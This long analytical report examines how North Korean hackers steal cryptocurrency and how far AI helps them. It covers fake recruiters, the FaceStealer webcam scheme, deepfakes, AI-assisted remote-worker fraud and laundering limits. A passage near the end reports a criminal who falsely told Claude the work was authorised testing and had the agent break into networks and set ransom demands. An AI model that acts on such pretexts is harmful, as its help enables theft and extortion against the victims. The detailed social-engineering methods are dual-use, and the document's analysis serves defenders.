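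Carlini and colleagues did not expect AI to help states much. They wrote that nation-states "already have all the resource they could need" and that the models of the day were worse than expert humans at finding and exploiting flaws. Their assessment of the models is now outdated. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes public demonstrations that year of models finding vulnerabilities in mature open-source software, which is much harder than finding them in neglected browser extensions.

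The point about resources fits North Korea poorly, because a state may have all it needs for one attack and still lack the specialists for ten. In TRM Labs' view, the country's best teams attack no more often than before but choose richer targets. A shortage of specialists could explain this pattern, but so could a preference for rich targets among teams that have plenty of time.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) offers a different prediction, in which an attacker seeks the largest total profit from many different victims and accepts a low success rate because each attempt costs so little. For North Korea, that would mean many small thefts. By CertiK's count, the 78 North Korean thefts of 2025 other than Bybit averaged about $7 million. Matching Binance would take nearly 900 thefts of that size, more than eleven times the number in 2025. Low-cost attempts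 could make small thefts a much bigger problem for victims and still contribute less to the state's budget than one more successful theft from a large exchange.

Defenders can buy the same models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that AI helps defenders by making it cheaper to read unfamiliar code, demonstrate a flaw and draft the repair, work for which they previously had less of a market. In the formula, A and T could fall while N rises. But attackers can use a known flaw until somebody repairs it, so the defenders' gain depends on how fast their engineers can work through the bug reports.

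### Which stage binds

Doubling any term before the minus sign in the formula doubles the income before wages. If this were always true in practice, there would be no bottleneck, and the thieves could work on whichever stage was easiest to improve.

Thieves can't keep more than 100% of the money, however. If 55% of the coins already escape freezing, perfect evasion would multiply the thieves' income by only 1.8. The Bangladesh Bank thieves, who got 8.5% of the money they tried to transfer, could have increased their take almost twelvefold by getting every payment through. A success rate of 1% per break-in attempt could in principle rise a hundredfold. When the thieves moved from banks to cryptocurrency, much of their remaining room for improvement moved from the payments to the break-in, where AI can help them more. If defenders froze 90% of the coins instead of 45%, they would cut the take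 from a theft by more than four-fifths, even if the thieves were just as good at breaking in.

Each stage also has a limited capacity, which simple multiplication does not account for. Suppose that launderers can move at most $3.5 billion out of reach before other companies react. Thieves who stole $12.6 billion from an exchange would then keep no more than those who stole $6.3 billion, and F would fall from about 55% to 28%. Getting better at deception and finding flaws would not increase their income until the laundering improved.

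Nobody has published a measurement of North Korea's laundering capacity. The slow cash-out after the Binance theft is weak evidence that this capacity limits income, because if the remaining coins are all cashed out within a year, the income will have been delayed but not much reduced. Capacity would limit income if thefts of this size happened every month and each new haul had to wait for the previous one to be laundered.

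Studies of ordinary cybercrime give some support to the idea that the later stages of a theft limit the income from it. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, treat criminals as entrepreneurs and ask what lets each crime start, what stops it from growing and where its limits lie. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, applied this approach to a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They name the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth, and find little sign that AI has disrupted the technical side of the business. They left out state hackers, who don't have customers to manage and are backed by a patient government.

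*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 AI-related expressions. In the hacking community, 1.04% of posts and comments contained one, compared with 0.04% in the laundering community. The laundering community had only five mentions, the earliest of them 27 months after the release of ChatGPT. Posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts about any other stage, which the paper attributes to the complexity of the work.

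Discussions on Dread may not show how North Korea's launderers use AI, because people can use a tool without discussing it, and the forum is in English, while TraderTraitor's launderers are mostly Chinese. If the launderers did resemble Dread's users, AI would be speeding up break-ins but not the cash-out. However, Greig reports that several blockchain security firms saw new, automated methods in the laundering of the Binance coins. Such automation could let launderers process more money even if it doesn't involve AI.

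Murray and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any single stage is decisive. In their nine models, AI's effect was spread over the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no one factor accounted for most of it. Because gains at each stage multiply, income before fees and wages would grow about two and a half times if AI improved each of N, A, T, V and F by a fifth, even though the change at any one stage would be modest. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and a panel of nine human experts also made estimates for one ransomware scenario. In that scenario, the humans' estimates of the added risk were higher, in places by more than a factor of ten.

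## Deceiving employees

North Korea's thieves usually get into a cryptocurrency company by deceiving someone who works there. An employee's computer can reach systems that the company blocks outsiders from reaching. The main alternative is to find a flaw in the company's software, which takes specialists. A flaw stops being useful once someone fixes it, but thieves can often fool a second engineer with the story that fooled the first.

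### False recruiters and long conversations

The FBI's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024) describes how North Korean teams pick a company and try to deceive dozens of its employees. Before writing to anyone, the operators read what those employees have posted on social media, particularly on professional networks. They then make up a story for each person based on the person's skills, business interests and acquaintances, and sometimes on details that the person believes few others know. A long conversation usually follows, and the operator who made the first contact, or a colleague, may spend considerable time on it before sending malware, so that the file arrives when the employee would find it natural to receive one.

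The story is often a job offer. A job offer explains why a stranger is writing, why the stranger asks about the target's work and why there is a test to download. It also gives the target a reason to keep the conversation from colleagues. TraderTraitor used one to reach Ginco before the theft from DMM Bitcoin. Federico Charosky of Quorum Cyber described fake job interviews as a common technique against engineers at exchanges, according to the Bloomberg article that Claims Journal reprinted. (North Koreans also apply for real jobs at foreign companies, which is a different scheme.)

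The FBI warned that North Korean hackers often succeed even against people who understand computer security well. The hackers know the cryptocurrency business, and the FBI found that they usually wrote "fluent or nearly fluent English".

That remark dates from September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, so some of the fluency that the FBI noticed may have come from a chatbot. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that North Korea and Iran were early to use AI to improve their social engineering, according to The Record's *Nation state hackers using Gemini for malicious campaigns*. Older thefts are better evidence of whether language was an obstacle before AI. The message that preceded the Slovenian theft, for example, dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

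In the same 2024 warning, the FBI advised people to check a new contact's identity on a separate platform, for example with a live video call. By about mid-2025, North Korean hackers were making money from faked video calls.

### FaceStealer

On 12 November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized cloud infrastructure behind a scheme called FaceStealer. The hackers had used it to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency within eighteen months, according to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026).

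The hackers use a previous victim's hijacked messaging account, including the contact list and old conversations, to write to one of that person's contacts. They suggest a call to catch up or discuss an investment, and send a link to a fake Zoom or Microsoft Teams meeting page that they run. When the target joins, they play a webcam recording of the previous victim, often together with recordings of other people. They then send a message in the previous victim's name about a sound problem on the target's side, and offer a "fix" that installs malware. By then they have also recorded the target's webcam, which gives them footage for the next call.

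Most of what the target sees in such a call is real. The account and the face belong to someone the target knows, and the messages can refer to things the two have discussed. The other participants add pressure, because the target seems to be the only one with a sound problem. This problem presumably also helps the attackers by moving the conversation into text, where nobody expects the person on the screen to answer aloud. According to Greig, Patrick Grandy, who runs the FBI's Los Angeles office, said that anyone who couldn't imagine falling for such a call was not thinking creatively enough.

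In several cases, the hackers waited months after getting in, and in some over a year, until the victim's wallet held more money. The FBI seized more than 900 recordings of victims. If each recording showed a different person who lost money, the average loss would be about $440,000. The true average could be higher or lower, because the FBI has not published the number of people robbed, and some victims may appear in more than one recording or have lost nothing.

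The hackers can afford to take their time because their labour costs little compared with the average take, even though that average is rough. At the $20,000 annual wage guessed earlier for North Korean hackers, a month of an operator's work costs less than $1,700. If each target took a month and only one in twenty fell for the scheme, the labour for one success would cost about $33,000, less than a tenth of the average take.

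The FBI also warned that the pool of targets and victims "grows exponentially", because each victim gives the hackers a new contact list. The number of possible targets may well grow that fast at first, but the number of victims probably can't for long, because people in a small industry share many contacts and someone has to write the messages, choose the footage and impersonate someone in each call.

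The hackers also targeted people who had little cryptocurrency to steal but who maintain open-source software, free programs that many other programs include as components. Malware planted in a popular component could reach millions of computers. Earlier in 2026 the hackers came close to achieving this with an important JavaScript library. They contacted its maintainer several times and then staged a Teams call in which the maintainer recognised at least one participant. Officials told Greig about several similar attempts, including recent ones against maintainers of software written in the programming language Rust.

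The FBI attributes FaceStealer to the group that security companies call CryptoCore or UNC1069, not to TraderTraitor. An FBI agent told Greig it was unclear whether the thieves had used FaceStealer against Binance. Binance lost nearly sixteen times as much in one theft as FaceStealer brought in over eighteen months.

### Deepfakes and real footage

The Justice Department called the campaign "Super Intelligence-Enabled" in its headline, which means only that the hackers used AI. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

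The FBI described a much smaller role for AI than that headline suggests. It said the scheme "overwhelmingly" relied on stolen footage of real victims. It also warned that the hackers had begun to make deepfakes, AI-generated videos that imitate a real person. They mostly imitated well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry, using public photos and videos. The FBI did not specify how much of the $400 million involved deepfakes, so AI's share is unknown.

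A stolen recording works best on people who know the person in it, and the hackers must first break into that person's computer to get it. With a deepfake, they can impersonate a famous investor in a meeting without hacking the investor. The FBI says this gives hackers more flexibility in choosing targets, and notes that the video only has to pass for webcam quality. This evidence suggests that AI does more to widen the choice of people to impersonate than to make each call convincing, since real footage was already convincing.

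Victims may not be able to tell which kind of video they saw. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes Mandiant's investigation of a break-in at a financial technology company. The hackers wrote to the victim from a cryptocurrency executive's hijacked Telegram account, built rapport and sent a link to a fake Zoom meeting. The victim told investigators that the call had shown what looked like a deepfake of another company's chief executive. Mandiant could not recover forensic evidence that the hackers had used AI.

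Given the FBI's later findings, the video could instead have been a genuine recording, which might look artificial because the person in it never reacts to the conversation. But a chief executive is the kind of prominent person the hackers prefer to imitate with deepfakes. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that the hackers stage fake meetings than that AI made the video.

Other evidence that this group fakes images is stronger. In November 2025, Google Cloud reported that UNC1069 had used deepfake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to get targets to install malware. Inman and Hernandez also cite the security company Kaspersky, which claimed that an overlapping group had altered images with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither account gives a success rate for the fakes.

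Inman and Hernandez also noticed how much effort the hackers spent on one person, whose computer had seven kinds of malware, an unusually large number. They concluded that the hackers wanted to steal cryptocurrency and to collect the victim's identity and data for later deceptions. FaceStealer also depends on reusing stolen identities and data.

### What the hackers asked Gemini to do

An AI company can see what people ask its models to do, so its records are better evidence than a victim's impression of a video. Google has published several accounts of North Korean hackers using its model Gemini. The Record reported that Google's findings resembled what several other AI companies had described over the previous two years.

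In November 2025, Google Cloud described UNC1069 asking Gemini about cryptocurrency concepts and where wallet programs keep their data. The group also had Gemini write messages on cryptocurrency themes, and it asked for work-related excuses and messages asking to reschedule a meeting, both in Spanish. Google took the requests for Spanish text as a sign that AI can help the hackers overcome language barriers and reach more people. Google observed the requests directly but inferred their purpose, writing that the messages were "likely" meant for social engineering. It disabled the account.

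Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes another North Korean group, UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters and mostly targets the defence industry. The group used Gemini to gather public information about valuable targets, looking up major defence and cybersecurity companies, particular technical jobs and their salaries. Salary research would help a false recruiter make a believable offer, because unrealistically high pay is one of the warning signs on the FBI's 2024 list. The cryptocurrency thieves also pose as recruiters, although UNC2970 was not after cryptocurrency in this case.

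Google could connect the research to an attack by one other group, whose nationality is unknown. That group asked Gemini for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent deceptive messages to all of those accounts. Google described no such link for UNC2970, so its findings show UNC2970's preparation but not whether anyone was deceived.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group also warned about "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over many messages before the attacker sends any malware. This would matter a great deal to North Korea, whose operators spend much of their time on such conversations. But Google did not name a North Korean group that had used a model to hold these conversations for it. Its closest example was APT42, an Iranian group that gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get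 the target to respond. Google wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI.

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described more ambitious research. Attackers had asked models to map large companies' relationships with outside firms and their staff hierarchies, especially in finance, security and human resources. One attacker tried to learn the exact model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of the target using it. Google noted that such research used to take a lot of manual work. It did not connect these examples to North Korea, though they match the preparation the FBI described in 2024.

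North Korean use of AI is probably wider than Google's records show, because Google sees only what happens on Gemini. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI developer. But a request to Gemini for a message doesn't prove that the hackers sent it, or that it worked better than one they would have written themselves.

The accounts also contain little about the hackers who steal the most. Google Cloud caught UNC4899, its name for TraderTraitor, using Gemini to write code, improve tools and research software flaws. But its examples of deception came from UNC1069, which had a smaller part in the cryptocurrency thefts of 2025 than UNC4899, according to Inman and Hernandez. These accounts don't document TraderTraitor using AI to write messages, though it may well do so, since the tools are cheap and its operators already use Gemini for other work.

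### The claim that AI helped in the largest thefts

On 1 April 2026, thieves stole $285 million from the DeFi service Drift, according to TRM Labs. People acting for North Korea had met Drift employees in person over several months, which TRM thought might be a first for the country's cryptocurrency thieves. The thieves had then got the people who controlled Drift's funds to approve transactions in advance without understanding what they would do, and they used those approvals to take the money in about twelve minutes.

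TRM wrote that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Korean operators use AI to research targets and for social engineering. The analysts pointed to the increased precision of attacks like the one on Drift. These attacks took weeks of manipulating complicated blockchain mechanisms, whereas earlier thefts had mostly relied on stolen keys.

TRM pointed to complicated work on the blockchain and inferred that AI had helped with research and deception. This is weak evidence, because a team with years of practice, good programmers and a patient employer could also plan a more precise attack without AI. Complicated blockchain work also doesn't quite support a conclusion about research and deception. The most unusual part of the deception was the series of in-person meetings, which people had to attend even if a model helped them prepare.

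Later news coverage stated the claim more firmly. After the Binance theft, the Bloomberg article in Claims Journal reported that some security experts "believe" the hackers use AI for research and deception. It gave TRM's April report, written six months before the theft, as the source of this assessment. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026), a news article published the same day, had a stronger headline, but its text made clear that this was the experts' assessment and that nobody had confirmed it.

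### Language, time and trust

AI could help these hackers write in languages they know poorly, spend less time on each target, and approach more people. The case for a large effect is weakest for English, because the hackers were deceiving foreign employees years before modern chatbots existed, and by 2024 they wrote English well, whether or not they had help. AI may make more difference in Spanish. If few operators speak it, a model would let the others work in it, and they could target companies that had been difficult to approach.

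The saving in time could be larger. Suppose an operator spends 100 hours on a target, 60 on research and writing and 40 on live conversation. A model that does nine-tenths of the research and writing cuts the total to 46 hours, so the operator can handle a little more than twice as many targets. Even if the model did all the research and writing, the operator could handle only two and a half times as many, because each target would still take 40 hours of conversation. These hours are invented, but conversation time would limit the gain under any such split. To save much more time, the hackers would have to let a model conduct the conversations, as Google warns they might.

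Building trust takes weeks, however quickly a model writes, but the operator doesn't have to work on it the whole time. An operator who is waiting for one engineer to answer can write to twenty others, and a model that keeps track of the twenty conversations would make this easier. Time was more of a constraint with Drift, where somebody had to travel and spend time with the employees. AI does little to increase the number of people North Korea can send to such meetings.

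Thieves gain little by contacting more people at a large exchange, where they already approach dozens of employees who can warn one another. Operators with spare time would probably turn to the many small companies, software developers and individuals with valuable wallets. If so, AI's help with deception should first lead to more thefts like FaceStealer, and only later, if at all, to more thefts as large as the one at Binance.

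Some defences still work against better fakes. The FBI expects its advice on FaceStealer to help whether the hackers play a stolen recording or a deepfake. Its 2024 advice to confirm a contact's identity on a separate, unconnected platform also still makes sense, provided that the employee starts the call and doesn't use a link or account the contact supplied. The employee then doesn't have to judge whether the face on the screen is real.

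## The labour of operators and fake remote workers

Saving operators' time helps North Korea most if the country can't easily train more of them. Nobody has published direct evidence of a shortage of operators. More is known about North Korea's IT workers, who take remote jobs abroad under false names. They also provide the best-documented example of AI doing skilled work for the country.

### Numbers, training and pay

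Kahan's estimate of 1,800 to 7,000 hackers is too wide to show whether North Korea is short of them. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team believes that more people than ever work on the country's hacking, and it has seen what appear to be new groups. The Reconnaissance General Bureau recruits talented graduates of Moranbong University, often people with elite connections. The state can evidently train more hackers, though a preference for the well connected would limit the number of candidates.

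Estimates of the number of IT workers are better, but they disagree. The UN Panel of Experts estimated in 2023 that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. In early 2025 the monitoring team counted only 1,000 to 2,000 abroad, mostly in China, and another 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, though it calls its count conservative. Part of the fall in the number abroad is probably real, because North Korea brought many workers home during and after the pandemic and now has more capacity for them to work from inside the country. The team thought Russia could take in 350 to 1,800 more during 2025.

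North Korea probably has no trouble finding volunteers. *Far from home* (Kim and Reddy, 2026) notes that the work offers technically skilled young people a chance to earn money that few other careers in the country can match. But IT workers traditionally spent years training at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). They also learn from one another. In one team in Laos, experienced workers taught newcomers technical skills and English before leaving.

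The state takes most of the workers' pay. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) puts its share at nearly 90%, and the monitoring team says some workers keep as little as 5%. Some of the money goes to the arms industry. The security company DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments over three months through Korea Ryonbong General Corp, a sanctioned defence company, according to SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026).

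The monitoring team estimates that IT workers brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before, and that those abroad earned an average of $10,000 a month. These figures are hard to reconcile with its headcount of 1,450 to 3,200 workers. At that rate, they would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of the revenue range. The team may have missed many workers, or its revenue estimate may be too high. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) gives a lower UN estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year. *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), also by the monitoring team, puts the government's income from all North Koreans working abroad in 2025 at $450 million to $800 million. Most of those people are ordinary labourers, so it seems unlikely that IT workers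 alone earned $800 million in 2024.

Even so, using a programmer who can bring in $120,000 a year for other work means losing that income. If North Korea has 7,000 hackers, the $660 million it stole in 2023 comes to about $94,000 each before laundering costs, less than the same people might have earned in remote jobs. The $7.4 billion stolen in 2026 comes to more than $1 million each. If the cost of labour is the lost income rather than the $20,000 wage guessed earlier, it rises from less than 2% of the 2026 thefts to about 11%. The 2023 comparison depends heavily on the headcount, since with only 1,800 hackers the thefts come to about $367,000 each.

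### How the remote jobs work

An IT worker first needs an identity that an employer will accept. Some workers invent a person, often with an AI-generated portrait and false references, while others steal or rent a real person's identity. They then apply for remote jobs, mostly in software development, and usually do real work for their pay.

An American employer often sends new staff a laptop, so the worker needs an accomplice in the United States to receive it. The accomplice keeps the laptop at home and installs software that lets the worker use it from abroad while appearing to be in the country. Investigators call a group of these laptops a laptop farm. Other helpers lend bank accounts or pass on the money.

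Court cases provide firmer figures than the national estimates. The US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang managed laptop farms in a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. The department has also published figures for Matthew Knoot, who ran a laptop farm in Nashville, and, in a separate notice, for Erick Prince, who placed workers through his recruiting firm.

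| Case | Companies deceived | Amount earned | Average per company | Companies' costs for checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | more than 100 | more than $5 million | about $50,000 | – |
| Knoot | at least 4 | more than $250,000 | about $62,500 | more than $500,000 |
| Prince | more than 64 | more than $943,000 | about $15,000 | more than $1 million |

The $15,000 average in the Prince case is six weeks' income for a worker who earns $10,000 a month. Many of these jobs must have been short or part-time, which suggests that keeping a job was at least as hard as getting one. In both cases where the costs are known, the companies spent more on checking and repairing their systems than they had paid the workers.

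A larger indictment accuses 14 people of making $88 million in six years through two North Korean companies in China and Russia. Their superiors ordered some of them to earn at least $10,000 a month, according to ITPro's *US charges 14 members of North Korean IT worker scam*.

The supply of foreign helpers may limit the scheme more than programming skill does. One company in Vladivostok agreed to take 25 North Korean IT workers for an average of at least $1,200 each a month. The average North Korean IT worker abroad earns about eight times that, and much of the difference probably comes from passing as someone a Western company would hire. Workers inside North Korea depend even more on foreign helpers.

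AI can write a worker's CV, but the schemes still need helpers to receive the laptops, and the police can arrest those helpers. In 2025 the US Justice Department announced one set of searches covering 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Gerut reports that at least nine Americans went to prison between the start of 2025 and May 2026. Knoot, who had received $15,100, and Prince, who had received $89,000, were each sentenced to 18 months. *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the Justice Department charged another 14 people and seized 187 devices in October 2026. Later that month the US Treasury imposed sanctions on eight North Koreans and two Russians over such schemes, according to *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals* (Sokolin, 2026).

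### Theft and extortion from inside

A remote worker may already have the access that a hacker would have to gain by deception. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a shift from what looked like ordinary software work to infiltration and, in some cases, data theft and financial crime. According to samczsun, some workers stayed at a company for up to a year before using their access to steal or break into other systems. HR Dive reports that during the 2025 crackdown, prosecutors charged four North Koreans with stealing more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies.

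A much larger theft failed after the coins had left the victim's control. In March 2024 a North Korean developer working on the blockchain game Munchables took coins worth $62.5 million. The services that could move them to another blockchain either capped each transfer at about $11,000 or imposed a two-week wait. The thieves managed to cash out only $6,220, and returned the coins the next day after talking to the creator of the blockchain. (The monitoring team's list of ten thefts by IT workers, the largest worth about $6 million, evidently leaves this one out, perhaps because the money went back.)

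38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) uses this case to argue that the monitoring team treats IT workers too much like hackers. The Munchables thieves understood smart contracts but knew little about laundering. North Korea could therefore have thousands of competent programmers and still lack enough people who can complete a large theft, including the laundering.

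IT workers and hacking teams can also work together, with the worker providing access and the team carrying out the hack. The monitoring team says this cooperation is increasing. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports a finding by Chainalysis that IT workers at cryptocurrency companies had used AI to disguise their locations, gained privileged information and caused large breaches.

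Other workers turn to extortion when they lose a job. Mandiant told the monitoring team that such attempts had increased since late October 2024 and now involved larger companies. Recently dismissed workers threatened to publish their former employer's data or give it to a competitor. Previously, workers who lost a job would recommend another of their own false identities as a replacement. The team suggests that they may now suspect the employer has found them out, which would make another application pointless. If so, better detection will cut off wages but may provoke more extortion.

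### What AI does for the remote workers

Anthropic linked many accounts to North Korean remote workers and examined how the workers used its model Claude. About 80% of the use looked like work for a current employer. By subject, 61% concerned the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% general programming, 10% job interviews and 3% the server side of software.

Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without help. Its simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook and what a smiley emoticon means. Yet the workers passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers. Anthropic argued that the need for years of training had probably limited how many workers North Korea could send out, and that AI had "effectively removed this constraint".

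That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic could see what people asked Claude to do but not what they could have done without it. Competent programmers also give routine work to a model, and the people who need the most help probably send the most requests. Still, someone who has to ask how to check whether a programming language is installed is unlikely to be an experienced engineer.

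Other North Koreans held such jobs long before chatbots could help them. Developers from the Laos team that trained its own newcomers worked for one American software company for eight years up to November 2024, starting about six years before ChatGPT's release. According to the monitoring team's national figures, the number of workers abroad had apparently fallen by early 2025, and their income was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2023. But a large effect of AI might not have shown up by then.

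The earnings of another team in Laos fit Anthropic's view better. The team earned more than $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024, and probably about $1.2 million of that from March 2023 to June 2024. If so, its monthly income rose from about $30,000 to $75,000 soon after ChatGPT appeared. But the pandemic was also ending, and the team may have grown.

More recent counts are far higher. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of the security company Pindrop, told Sabin that North Koreans had sent 1 in 343 of the job applications his company saw in 2025 and 1 in 47 in 2026. These figures cover only Pindrop's customers, who may worry about such fraud more than most employers. Pindrop also sells tools for spotting fake applicants, and some of the rise could come from improvements in those tools.

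Successful infiltration seems to have grown more slowly. CrowdStrike, another security company, identified 33 operations by the IT workers in March 2025 and 45 in March 2026, a rise of 36%, while Pindrop's share of applications rose more than sevenfold. The companies have different customers and count different things, so their figures can't be used to calculate a success rate. CrowdStrike also says that the scheme's volume doubled during 2025, faster growth than its two monthly counts suggest. Even so, one would expect a gap like this if AI made applications very easy to submit without making employers much easier to fool. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike called the scheme "high tempo, low sophistication", though he said the workers had become very good at looking like ideal candidates.

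The hackers use these models too. According to the monitoring team, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Koreans, some linked to CryptoCore, had used its tools to fix code and research hacking tools and cryptocurrency. CryptoCore and TraderTraitor both got ChatGPT accounts, and in 2025 TraderTraitor also got accounts with the Chinese service DeepSeek. A ban by one American company would therefore not leave the hackers without a model.

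Anthropic's experience with a group of fake recruiters also suggests that bans have limited effect. In October 2024 the company banned two of the group's four new accounts before anyone had typed a request, and the group abandoned the other two. The group still went on to develop new malware, either with other models or without any, and outside researchers say it compromised more than 140 victims.

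### AI agents in real break-ins

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and choose its next step based on the results, so a person can give it a goal instead of instructions for each step. Agents that could do a hacker's work inside a victim's network would ease any shortage of specialists.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies and healthcare providers. The agent searched for vulnerable networks, collected passwords, moved through the victims' systems and helped to choose which data to steal. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic judged that one person had done what would normally take a team.

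The criminal set the goal, wrote standing instructions on preferred methods and which targets to prioritise, and told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions within those limits. It did not estimate how much of the work Claude did or give a figure for ransoms paid.

These victims were much easier to exploit than an exchange. The criminal could attack whichever networks turned out to be vulnerable, and needed only to steal data and threaten to publish it. TraderTraitor targets companies for their money, and earns nothing until it gets a transfer accepted.

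Anthropic also found a Chinese group using Claude over nine months against Vietnamese targets, apparently including major telecommunications companies and government databases. The group used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories in a standard list of attackers' tactics, though that count doesn't measure how much of the work Claude did. The group's members were already skilled in several technologies, and they ran the campaign themselves while using Claude as an adviser, analyst and programmer.

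In November 2025 Anthropic described another Chinese state campaign and said Claude had carried out much of the intrusion work itself. Some security researchers objected that the company had published too little technical evidence to check the claim.

There is no comparable public account of a North Korean theft. At Binance the thieves moved the money in as little as 20 minutes, and the exchange's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said they had used a mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis told Sabin the transactions were too frequent for a person to have approved each one. This points to automation, as with the laundering, but not necessarily to an AI agent.

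People also still seem to do much of the work in other break-ins. CrowdStrike found that intrusions at financial companies in which a human attacker worked inside the network rose 43% in two years. If agents were replacing these people, such intrusions should be falling. However, an investigator may mistake an agent that types commands one at a time for a person.

### Experts, ordinary staff and extra attempts

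So far AI has done more to raise the output of ordinary staff than to replace North Korea's best hackers. A weak programmer can use it to produce the routine code and business English that a remote job requires, and to apply for more jobs with little extra effort. The benefit will shrink if helpers and usable identities run short, because a worker who gets more job offers still needs somewhere to send the employers' laptops.

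The extortion campaign is the best evidence that AI can replace experts, at least for attacks on poorly defended organisations. Anthropic also found a British criminal who seemed unable to write encryption software without Claude but was selling working ransomware for $400 to $1,200. Both cases date from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. But neither criminal had to understand how a particular exchange approves transfers, get around those checks and move billions of dollars out before anyone reacted.

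AI may also be helping North Korea's existing hacking teams make more attempts. A group that CrowdStrike calls Stardust Chollima tripled its pace of attacks in the last quarter of 2025 and targeted at least 21 cryptocurrency and financial technology companies in two months. It used AI to create fake people and offices for sham job interviews. CrowdStrike counted attacks rather than successful thefts, and the group could also have sped up by adding staff.

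If AI were replacing scarce experts, less specialised teams should start carrying out very large thefts, and TraderTraitor's share of the stolen money should fall from the roughly 90% it took in 2024 and most of 2025. FaceStealer and one of the two large thefts of April 2026 show that other North Korean groups can steal large sums too, but CryptoCore, which ran FaceStealer, is also a specialist team. TraderTraitor's Binance theft alone makes up about 85% of the $7.4 billion that TRM Labs attributes to North Korea in 2026. Because one theft dominates the total, the number of different teams that steal more than, say, $100 million would be a better measure than TraderTraitor's share.

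## Finding flaws in software and smart contracts

Anyone can send a transaction to a smart contract, and the program follows its rules whoever the sender is. A thief who finds a flaw in one therefore doesn't need to deceive an employee or get hired by the company behind it. If AI made such flaws easy to find, North Korea could skip much of the slow work of winning people's trust. But its largest thefts have mostly depended on deceiving people rather than on flaws in contract code.

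### How often thefts depend on flaws

According to TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft*, the largest losses of 2023 to 2025 came mostly from stolen keys, compromised signers and hijacked suppliers. Even in the bridge thefts of 2021 and 2022, such as the Ronin theft, the thieves targeted the parties that held the keys, not the code.

TRM calls these infrastructure attacks. They brought in $2.2 billion in 2025, or 76% of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide, according to TodayOnChain's summary of TRM's figures. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* puts the total at $2.87 billion in nearly 150 hacks, including $1.46 billion stolen from Bybit. Without Bybit, infrastructure attacks account for about $740 million of the remaining $1.41 billion, or just over half. Flaws in contracts therefore matter a good deal to cryptocurrency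 thieves in general, but much less in the very large thefts that bring in most of North Korea's money.

The first half of 2026 fits this pattern. Thieves carried out more hacks than in any earlier six-month period, and the increase came overwhelmingly from attacks on contract code, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. Those attacks accounted for only a small share of the money stolen. Most of the losses came in April, when North Korean hackers robbed Drift and KelpDAO.

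TRM's categories describe how thieves got control of the money, which may differ from how they first got in. A theft that began with a browser flaw and ended with stolen keys would presumably count as an infrastructure attack. In 2024 Microsoft caught a North Korean group it calls Citrine Sleet attacking the cryptocurrency industry through a previously unknown flaw in Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, according to The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*. Similar flaws may therefore have helped in some of the thefts behind TRM's 76%.

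### Drift and KelpDAO

The thefts from Drift and KelpDAO did not exploit flaws in contract code, even though both DeFi services held their money in smart contracts.

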